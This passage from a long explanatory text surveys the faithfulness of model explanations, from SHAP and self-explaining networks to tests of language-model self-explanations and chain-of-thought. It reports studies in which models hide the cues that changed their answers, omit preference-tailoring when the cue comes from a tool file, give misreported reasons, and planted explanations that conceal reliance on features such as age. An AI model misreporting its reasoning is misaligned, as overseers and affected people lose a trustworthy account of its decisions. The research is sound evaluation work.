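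| Insurance customers | 85 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.0 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The overlap never reached 1, probably because of how it was measured. Marques-Silva and colleagues find the result surprising and conclude that SHAP always got at least something wrong. But if the measure stops after five places, two identical lists score 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, and with only four features they score 0.94. The highest score reported is 0.97 for two of the smaller datasets and 0.94 for Iris, which has four features, so the tools probably agreed completely on some instances.

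The low averages on the larger datasets show only that the tools disagree. Concluding that SHAP is wrong assumes that sufficiency is the right standard and that the sample is good enough to test it. For the digits, nuSHAP had about 2,900 images of 784 pixels each, a sample so small that a few pixels can easily look sufficient when they are not. The claim that nuSHAP is "guaranteed" not to mislead therefore holds only for the sample.

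Features that nearly duplicate each other make any ranking fragile. If a form records both total debt and monthly repayments, a model may rely on either one and switch to the other when retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, and they checked the proof by computer. They propose averaging the SHAP scores of many models, but the average describes the group rather than the model that made the decision.

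### What exact scores cost

Guy Van den Broeck and others showed in 2021 that, when features are independent, computing exact SHAP scores is about as hard as computing the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for decision trees and for deterministic decomposable circuits, a class of logical circuits that includes the compiled diagrams described earlier. For models that can express any formula, computing the average requires counting satisfying assignments.

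| Model | Exact SHAP scores of the decision | Exact corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full table of inputs and outputs | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | no polynomial-time method known |
| Deterministic decomposable circuit | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Linear classifier | #P-hard, but fast with small whole-number points | #P-hard, but fast with small whole-number points |
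| Tree ensemble or neural network | #P-hard | coNP-hard |

Boosted trees can avoid this problem if the lender wants to explain the total S rather than the class. Additivity lets a program score each tree separately and add up the results in polynomial time. This is an advantage of SHAP, but the scores then explain a number that the applicant never sees.

### What the scores cannot reveal about small changes

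Applicants often take a positive score for income to mean that earning more would help. Blair Bilodeau and others proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such inferences can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every scoring method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus its average, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's rates of change along a path from a baseline input. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich family, such as neural networks, whose members can change shape near the instance and offset that change elsewhere.

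For example, suppose a model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns €2,000 a 60% chance of repaying, and its average prediction across applicants is 40%. Completeness then fixes the score for income at 0.2. But the model's curve could be rising, falling or flat around €2,000, as long as its predictions at other incomes keep the average at 40%. All three models give income the same score, but a small raise helps the applicant only if the curve is rising.

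Bilodeau and others express this as a limit on tests. Suppose a test uses only the scores to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near the instance. In the worst case, the test's true positive rate and true negative rate add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The same limit applies to finding out whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore, and to advising applicants which way to change a feature. The theorem doesn't cover the corrected scores, because they are not linear in this sense, but they contain no information about direction anyway.

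The theorem does not rule out learning these things by other means. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the distance of its value from the average, so the weight is easy to recover. The gradient, the model's rate of change at the instance, shows the effect of a very small change. To find the effect of a larger change, the lender can rerun the model with an income of €2,100. This works well for a few features, but the number of runs multiplies when many can change together.

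## Building a model that outputs its own explanation

The methods so far explain the decisions of a model that has already been trained. A developer can instead build a model that outputs an explanation with each decision, which takes almost no extra time. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on how the parts of the model are connected and on what the training rewards, because these determine whether the model uses what it reports to make the decision.

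### Predicting from a few selected words

One early design splits the model in two. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector, which reads a whole text and keeps a few of its words, together with a predictor, which sees only the words that the selector kept. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Both parts learn by minimizing a single cost:

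prediction error + λ₁ · (words kept) + λ₂ · (switches between kept and dropped words)

The second term keeps the excerpt short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words.

Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews that rate a beer's look, smell and palate separately. When the model predicted the rating for look, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that people had marked as describing the beer's appearance. For a rival model that weights words by relevance, the figure was 81%. This test measures plausibility, because it compares the excerpt with what people would have picked. Faithfulness seems to follow from the design, because the predictor receives only the selected words, although the selector receives the whole review.

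### Weights that change with the input

In a linear model, each feature's weight shows how the feature affects the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept this form but let a neural network choose new weights for every input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly a concept is present in the input, and θᵢ(x) is its weight for that input. The concepts can be the raw features or patterns the network learns, such as a kind of pen stroke. The explanation is the list of concepts with their weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations to be explicit (easy to understand), faithful (the weights reflect real importance) and stable (similar for similar inputs). Their formal definition therefore requires a small number of meaningful concepts, contributions that do not interact,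 and weights that change little between inputs with similar concepts.

Without the requirement on the weights, the formula guarantees very little. Suppose applicant A has found a guarantor, and the lender uses the scorecard with two points for income and one each for debt and the job. A network could give income, debt, job and guarantor the weights (2, 1, 1, 0), but switch to (0, 0, 0, 4) whenever an applicant like A has a guarantor. The total is 4 in both cases, so the false explanation does not reduce accuracy.

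Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discourage this with a stability penalty:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

∇f(x) is the gradient of the score, and J(x) contains the rates at which the concepts change with the raw inputs. If the concepts are the raw features, the penalty is the distance between the weights and the gradient. A guarantor never changes A's total, so the gradient is (2, 1, 1, 0). The first set of weights has a penalty of 0, and the second has a penalty of √22, or about 4.7.

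The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting. The model's explanations also changed much less than those of LIME or SHAP when the input changed slightly.

Their test of faithfulness is less convincing. They set one concept's weight to zero and measured how far the prediction dropped. If A's weights are (0, 0, 0, 4), zeroing the last one removes all four points, which would seem to confirm that the guarantor decided the loan. But the network computed that weight from the whole application, so other parts of the application may also have affected the decision.

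Researchers still use the design, for example in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025). One drawback is that the learned concepts have no names, so the developer shows the reader the training images that most strongly activate each concept. The reader then has to guess what the images have in common.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and others proposed in 2020, use concepts that people define in advance. The first part of a lender's network could estimate income, debt and job security from bank statements, and the second part would use only those three estimates to decide whether to lend. Somebody has to label the training data with the concepts, and the model may lose accuracy if the concepts leave out something useful.

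### Training a network to output a sufficient set

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) trains networks to output sufficient sets. It proves that finding a smallest set for an already trained network is NP-complete even in the easiest setting, where the features outside the set take fixed baseline values. Its alternative, sufficient subset training, has the network output a score between 0 and 1 for every feature along with the usual prediction. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.

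For applicant B, the network might predict approval and give income 0.9, debt 0.8, the job 0.3 and the guarantor 0.1. The explanation is then {income, low debt}. During training, the program makes a second pass, in which it keeps B's income and debt, changes the job and the guarantor, and runs the network again. The training minimizes the sum of three losses:

- The prediction loss is high if the first pass gives the wrong class.
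- The faithfulness loss is high if the second pass does not give the same class as the first.
- The size loss is the sum of the feature scores, which is 2.1 for B. Without it, the network could simply keep every feature.

The developer sets the weights of the last two, and giving the size loss more weight makes explanations shorter but less reliable. The developer also chooses how the second pass changes the free features, and each option corresponds to a kind of sufficiency described earlier. Baseline masking sets the free features to fixed values, such as black for every pixel. Probabilistic masking draws their values at random. Robust masking runs an attack, which is a quick search for an adversarial example.

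Bassan and colleagues compared networks trained with robust masking against three methods that explain ordinary networks: Anchors, SIS (another search for small sufficient sets) and a gradient-based search. The table gives the average share of the input kept in an explanation, how often the explanation withstood an attack on the other pixels, and the time per explanation.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs |
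|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, withstood 97.5%, 0.1 s | 20.9%, withstood 86.5%, 0.8 s | 20.3%, withstood 88.9%, 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4%, withstood 98.1%, 4.3 s | 0.9%, withstood 84.6%, 195 s | 0.2%, withstood 77.3%, 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, withstood 97.6%, 1.1 s | 60.7%, withstood 92.4%, 15 s | 79.0%, withstood 90.9%, 267 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4%, withstood 99.3%, under 0.001 s | 13.0%, withstood 90.4%, under 0.001 s | 0.5%, withstood 80.9%, under 0.001 s |

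The gain in speed is very large, although training takes at least twice as much computation as usual. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on the digits but fell by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

On text, the explanations were reliable but long. Networks trained with baseline masking kept 29% of the words in film reviews, and 98% of these explanations preserved the prediction when a mask symbol replaced all the remaining words. SIS did about as well with 23% of the words. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the trained network kept 39% of the words and preserved the prediction 96% of the time, while SIS kept 13% and preserved it 49% of the time. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both tasks.

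Training encourages sufficiency but does not prove it. On ImageNet, the attack found counterexamples to almost one explanation in five. On the digits, it found none for 99.3% of explanations, but a verifier that searched the same region completely might find some.

The short explanations may also be less informative than they look. Robust masking resembles adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small changes anywhere in the image. If no change within the radius can alter the prediction, even an empty set of pixels is a sufficient explanation. An explanation that keeps about 11 of a digit's 784 pixels may therefore show mainly that the network has become robust.

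### An agent that acts on its own reports

A network can also describe its internal state in words. The usual tool is a decoder, a small add-on network that translates the state into terms that people understand. But a decoder can find information in the state that the system never uses. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, set out five criteria for a method of explanation:

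- It is grounded, so its terms mean something to people.
- It is flexible enough to produce explanations in different forms.
- It interferes little with the system's training and performance.
- It scales to networks of any size.
- It is faithful, which they would ideally test by changing the report and seeing whether behaviour changes to match.

By these criteria, decoders fail on faithfulness. Concept bottlenecks are grounded and faithful by design, but they interfere with the system and are less flexible.

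Roy and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated building where four ducks, each with a made-up name such as "gavagai", stand in four rooms. The agent has to find the duck it is told to collect, and the names occasionally change places. A decoder reports which room the agent believes each named duck is in.

Feeding these reports back to the agent hardly helped, because the agent already has the same information in memory and can ignore them. In causal self-talk, the training program therefore sometimes resets the agent's memory to an earlier state but lets the agent keep the latest report. The agent then has to rely on that report to find the duck.

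The researchers tested the result by inserting a false report that put the duck in a random room and recording where the agent went next. Ordinary decoders had no effect on the agent's behaviour, and decoders whose reports went back to the agent had almost none. Causal self-talk made the agent much more likely to go to the reported room. The effect was weaker when the reports were sentences, and one of the three training variants did not work with sentences.

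However, the researchers reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a report. This shows that the agent follows the report when it has no recent memories, but it might still ignore the report if its memory were intact. The reports also describe only where the ducks are, so they cannot reveal the agent's goals or plans.

### When the selection is a code

Even an explanation that does control the decision can be meaningless. Suppose a selector may keep one word of each film review. It reads the whole review, then keeps the first word if the review is positive and the last word if it is negative:

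| Review | Word kept | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "The plot drags, but I adored it" | The (first) | positive |
| "The cast tried hard, but I hated it" | it (last) | negative |

The predictor only has to detect which position the word came from. If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor is always right, even though "The" and "it" contain no information about either film. The explanation also passes the causal test, since showing the predictor the last word instead of the first reverses its answer. But it is unfaithful to the model as a whole, because the selector made the decision using words like "adored", which it then withheld from the predictor.

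Training rewards this solution because it has no prediction error and the shortest possible excerpt. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor keeps at most one feature. They also found this in practice with L2X, an existing method of this type, which classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

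To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor on randomly chosen subsets of the features, a method they call EVAL-X. Because the subsets are random, knowing which features are visible gives no information about the class, so this predictor has to use their values. It was only 11.4% accurate on the pixels L2X selected, little better than guessing among ten digits. They also trained a selector to work with a predictor of this kind. The combined model was 93.8% accurate, and the EVAL-X predictor was still 86.7% accurate on its selections.

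Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave an exact definition. Let v be a set of features with values a, and let Eᵥ = 1 mean that the selector chose v. The explanation encodes the class y if, for some explanations that the selector gives with nonzero probability,

P(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ P(y | xᵥ = a)

Knowing that the selector chose these features gives more information about the class than knowing their values. Suppose a lender's selector shows only low debt when income is also sufficient, and never otherwise. If all 16 applicants are equally likely, half of those with low debt get the loan. But everyone whose explanation is {low debt} gets it, because the selection depends on income even though the explanation doesn't show it.

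EVAL-X can score this subtler kind of code too highly. In one experiment by Puli and colleagues, each picture contained two animal photographs and a colour that determined which of the two decided the label. A selector that showed the deciding photograph but hid the colour scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, where higher is better. One that always showed the same photograph, and so encoded nothing, scored −0.61. Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information carried by the selection. It reversed the order, giving the first selector −0.87 and the second −0.61. Estimating the penalty requires training further models, and a poor estimate can still give the wrong ranking.

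They also found encoding in explanations by the language model Llama 3. The model judged reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The researchers told it to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

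### Codes in graph networks

Graph neural networks classify structures made of linked parts, such as molecules. Self-explaining versions first extract a small part of the graph and then classify that part. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) found weaknesses both in these networks and in the usual measures of faithfulness. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, on some tasks, the smallest part that settles the class has zero faithfulness. But its standard of faithfulness is demanding, because changing the explanation must also change the prediction. If a lender approves anyone with low debt or a stable job, {low debt} is a correct abductive explanation for an applicant with both, but it fails this standard because the applicant would still be approved without it.

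*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to excuse. In their example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. A network can count the red and blue nodes, then output the violet node as its explanation for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. Azzolin and colleagues proved that several popular designs can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations like these.

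A dishonest developer can also train a model to give misleading explanations. The researchers trained three designs on four datasets to output explanations the researchers had chosen, such as background pixels or punctuation. In 11 of the 12 cases the networks reproduced the chosen explanations almost exactly, and accuracy never fell by more than about two points. A lender could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on age.

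Existing tests often failed to detect the planted explanations. Some tests delete everything except the explanation and run the network again. If only the green node is left, blue nodes don't outnumber red ones, so the network again predicts "negative" and the explanation passes. The researchers' test keeps the explanation and combines it with many subsets of the rest. With five red nodes and three blue ones, deleting three red nodes changes the prediction to "positive", which shows that the green node was not sufficient.

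This test rejected about half of the planted explanations on the coloured graphs, where some established tests rejected almost none. On digit images, it rejected nearly all of them. It can also reject good explanations, because a graph with missing parts may look unlike anything in the training data. And it cannot detect when an explanation includes unnecessary parts. One network gave the entire graph as its explanation for every film review and passed every time.

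Codes also appeared under ordinary training, when nobody had planted them. One design explained its digit classifications with background pixels, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another design, trained on the same images, correctly picked out the digit, and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. So a developer can't tell from the task alone whether a code will emerge.

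Sufficient subset training may be vulnerable too, although its second pass runs the whole network. With random masking, its explanations of digits kept only about five pixels yet preserved the prediction 99.1% of the time. The second pass shows the network those five pixels surrounded by random noise, which does not look like a real digit. The network could learn to treat such images as a code while classifying real digits normally. The reported results do not show whether this happened.

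### What to check before trusting the explanations

The most important check is whether each explanation is sufficient for the whole model, including the selector. The test gives the features outside the explanation new, realistic values, and the selector must choose a new explanation each time. The explanation {low debt} fails if the test includes an applicant with low debt and insufficient income. If the model is too large for a solver, failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that the explanation is sufficient.

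The lender can first search its own records for two applicants who match on an explanation's features but received different decisions from the model. This comparison needs no further training, and it would detect the film-review code as soon as a negative review began with "The".

A separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input values, as in EVAL-X, shows whether the selected values are informative in themselves. It should learn from the model's decisions instead of the true outcomes if the goal is to explain the model. A large drop in accuracy compared with the model's own predictor is a warning sign, but a small drop does not rule out a hidden feature, as the experiment with the animal photographs showed.

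A sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence that a model relies on the information it cites, because Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to give explanations close to the ones people expected while relying on other information. An outside auditor therefore needs to be able to run the model on inputs they choose. A file of past decisions and explanations is not enough, since the lender controls both the training and the choice of cases.

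## Testing what a language model says about its own decisions

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read each application, make the decision, and write the applicant a letter giving the reasons. No solver can check that letter, because the network is far too large to encode and "your income was the main factor" does not specify which features to hold fixed or how the others may vary.

But a tester can change the form, for instance by removing A's guarantor, and see whether the model behaves as its letter implies. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, and researchers test that text in similar ways.

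### Planting a hint

In 2023 Miles Turpin and others added cues to questions to bias a model's answers, then checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the cues. A typical cue is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model changes its answer to B when the cue is added, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The hints always suggest a wrong answer, and the test uses only questions that the model gets right without them, so its ordinary mistakes do not count as hint-following. The questions are open-ended, which makes it unlikely that the model will land on the hinted answer by guessing. A second language model, the judge, then reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is

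(answers that switched to the hint and credit it) / (answers that switched to the hint)

Turpin's models almost never cited the cue as a reason. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that a 2025 study extended this work to reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering, and found that they also rarely mentioned hints that had influenced their answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked two models to explain their answers afterwards. When a planted cue had changed the answer to a multiple-choice question, the small Qwen3-8B cited it 9% of the time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B 38%. When the cue was the user's opinion about a moral dispute, the figures were 1% and 0%.

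Where a cue appears strongly affects how often a model's reasoning records the cue's influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They planted evidence of the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, either in the user's message or in a file returned by a software tool. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference; a mention of the preference was not enough. All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the same text came from the tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of all cued answers that followed the preference without recording the decision was also higher for the tool on every model, and warning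 the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. A lender's model might therefore record that it tailored its answer to a remark in the applicant's message, but not record this when the same remark appears in a credit file.

The comparison is more reliable than the rates. A second judge model confirmed the main findings, but for all 15 it found recorded decisions more often than the first judge did.

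The usual score also has a loophole because it counts only cases in which the hint mattered. Karvonen and colleagues added cases in which the user's opinion agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. They showed the conversations to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to explain the answers. It attributed every answer to the user's opinion, whether or not the opinion had made a difference. Those explanations would get a perfect score on the usual measure, even though they are no better than guessing at identifying when the opinion mattered.

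*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a simple add-on also gets a perfect score of 1. If an explanation does not cite the hint as a reason for the answer, the add-on deletes the hint and runs the model again. The answer reverts to the one given without the hint, so the case no longer counts towards the score, and only cases whose explanations cite the hint remain. This stops the hint from having a hidden influence, but it does not make the model better at explaining its other decisions.

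Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that leading models increasingly resist planted cues, which leaves fewer cases to score. A model that ignores such cues can still misreport its reasons for ordinary decisions. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 attempts and cited its popularity in its reasoning. When they moved the show to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

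### Changing one thing at a time

That experiment edited something already in the prompt instead of adding a hint. Katie Matton and others built a systematic version in 2025. A language model lists the concepts in a question and the values each could take, and the test then changes one concept at a time. If changing the applicant's age alters the decision, an explanation that leaves out age is incomplete.

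Such edits can uncover unexpected causes. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, giving the range of a random number as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Their program finds such odd behaviour and tries 5 to 15 edits to explain it, for about $1 to $2 per case.

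A tester can also ask the model which edit to the input would change its decision, and then try that edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming such edits. Prompts that guided the models with a rationale made the explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people would pick, but less faithful, because the edits changed the decision less often.

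Testing one change at a time misses reasons that work together. Changing only A's debt or only A's job doesn't reverse the approval, so the test would mark a letter as false even if it correctly gave both as reasons.

They can also produce unlikely or impossible people. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton's method to their own data, it produced an executive on an entry-level salary and a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

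### Letting an observer predict

Another approach is to test whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's decisions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure. An observer, usually another language model, first sees the original input, the model's answer and a changed input, and predicts the model's answer to the changed input. The observer then predicts again with the explanation added. Any improvement in its predictions is called the simulatability gain.

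A gain of six points is more impressive when the observer had little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement possible. If a₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it,

normalised gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If an observer predicts 80 of 100 cases correctly, and 86 after reading the explanations, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20, for a score of 0.30. Explanations that allow perfect prediction score 1, useless ones score 0, and misleading ones score below 0.

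Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made yes-or-no judgements about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and chose between two outcomes in trolley problems about self-driving cars. Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of cases. For the six datasets of ordinary records, both cases in a pair came from the data, which avoided describing impossible people, and differed in at most two features, which allowed some reasons to interact. Five other language models served as observers, and the results are averages over them.

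| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

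Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains ranging from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain. The very smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size larger models were not clearly better, and extra reasoning effort made little difference.

The gain varied widely by dataset and model. Across all models, it was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the trolley problems, where observers did worse with some models' explanations than without them. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −30% there.

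Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. This count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong anyway, so the label is a little unfair, but it fits some of the examples. In one trolley problem, a car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that a car should not actively steer into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve into the men. Each model answered each version only once, so chance might explain the reversal in one model, but it is a less plausible explanation for the same reversal in both.

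Changing two features at once can show that an explanation is incomplete without showing which feature it left out. In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and it explained this mainly by her being an executive. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, and this pair alone cannot show which of the two mattered.

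### Would any good explanation have helped?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether an observer would benefit from any sensible account of the case, whoever wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one by a model that came from a different family but had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
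| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped observers more than other models' explanations did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, a disputed idea that also matters for training. But the other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Observers therefore mostly learned how language models in general tend to reason about such a case, and only two to four points of the gain came from the model explaining itself.

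Those few points can still matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low pay for her age and education. When the researchers gave her a longer tenure and a higher degree, only GPT-5.2 changed its prediction. All five observers predicted both results correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

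Explanations also reduce the observers' tendency to predict a different decision when the input changes. Without explanations, the three weaker observers wrongly predicted a change in 30% to 39% of the cases where the decision stayed the same. Explanations cut this to between 15% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues treat this as a benefit of the explanations, but part of the gain may come from text that merely makes the original answer sound settled.

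The choice of observer also affects the score. With Qwen3-32B as the observer, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 0.34. With the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a gain of 0.23. Scores from different observers are therefore not directly comparable.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem: a model acting as observer may do the task itself. They balanced their cases so that an observer who always gave the true answer would match the tested model half the time. Observers who knew only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, presumably because they made many of the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed little. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevented observers from doing the task themselves,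 but then the best "explanation" revealed which name each label stood for and contained no information about how the model decides.

These observers had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. Mayne and colleagues' design is also less vulnerable to explanations that just repeat the original answer, because the observer always sees that answer and the design subtracts how well the observer does without an explanation.

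Karvonen and colleagues ran a harder test, using odd behaviours they had collected from open-ended conversations. They gave observers a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Without special training, neither of the two models tested gave explanations that improved the observers' predictions over the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne's because the kind of task is different. That seems likely, since a model judging a heart patient can list the usual risk factors and often be right, but general knowledge wouldn't suggest that a variable's name caused an arithmetic mistake. Mayne's positive result therefore applies best to decisions like the lender's, about forms with a few familiar features.

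### Do the tests suit language models at all?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so if its answer changes after the input is edited, the change may be due to chance. It can also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, so an edit may change the answer for a reason unrelated to the edit's meaning. Asking for an explanation can itself alter the decision, so the tester may be studying a decision that the model would not otherwise have made.

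Running each input many times is a practical answer to the first objection. Mayne and colleagues also estimated how much randomness lowers the normalised gain. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have a gain of 77.8%, but the actual figure was 35.6%. Randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Their reply about wording is weaker. Three versions of the prompt gave gains between 26% and 30%, but they tested only one model on three datasets, and varied only the role the prompt assigned, such as "physician" or "cardiologist". This doesn't show how the model reacts to a missing comma. A tester can find out by making a few edits that don't affect the prompt's meaning and counting how often the decision changes.

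The objection about asking is correct and limits what a test covers, but the test is still valid. In Mayne's study, the models explained their decisions for every original and changed case, so the results apply to models that decide and explain together. If a lender's system decides first and writes letters only for applicants who complain, the lender has to test it in that order.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model may still predict a review's sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses it. They concede that the explanation could equally have been unfaithful, which is the better reading if it attributed the prediction to those words. They do not discuss prediction by an observer, because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they offer no direct argument against Mayne's measure. They would rather judge explanations by whether people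 can act on them, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so the lender still needs a test of faithfulness.

### When tests disagree

A tester can also alter a model's chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, or replacing it with a row of dots, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have needed the reasoning. But that doesn't prove the reasoning false, since the model may have had a second way to reach the same answer, just as A had a second ground for approval.

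Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, checked whether such tests measure the same thing. They trained three small models to do better on one test and measured their scores on the others. Among four tests that alter the reasoning, an improvement on one carried over to another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If all four measured a single quality, improvements should have carried over nearly every time. They carried over more reliably when the models were trained on a different test, which makes the model forget the facts behind a step and checks whether the answer changes. The study left out tests that use planted hints because their results depend on how one decides that an explanation has acknowledged the hint.

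For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with the explanations shown to users. Observers predicted better from the explanations, even though these averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. A monitor looking for a hidden motive might still prefer the reasoning, because the model was not selecting what to show a reader. A lender should test the text it intends to rely on, and report which test it used along with the score.

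### A checklist for the lender

1. Vary the features that the letters credit, and also those they leave out but that might matter, such as age. Take the changed applications from real records where possible. Move some facts from the form to the credit file, since models may be less open about what they find there.
2. Change one feature at a time to see which matter alone, then two together to catch cases like A's debt and job. Going much further helps little. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain fell as the cases grew further apart.
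3. Include plenty of cases in which the model's decision is surprising or wrong, as Poché and colleagues advise. On easy cases an observer can predict the decision without reading the letter.
4. Run each application repeatedly. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per prompt and counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved it by at most 15. Smaller effects need more runs, and *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of hint-following, used 200 to 500 for each question and condition.
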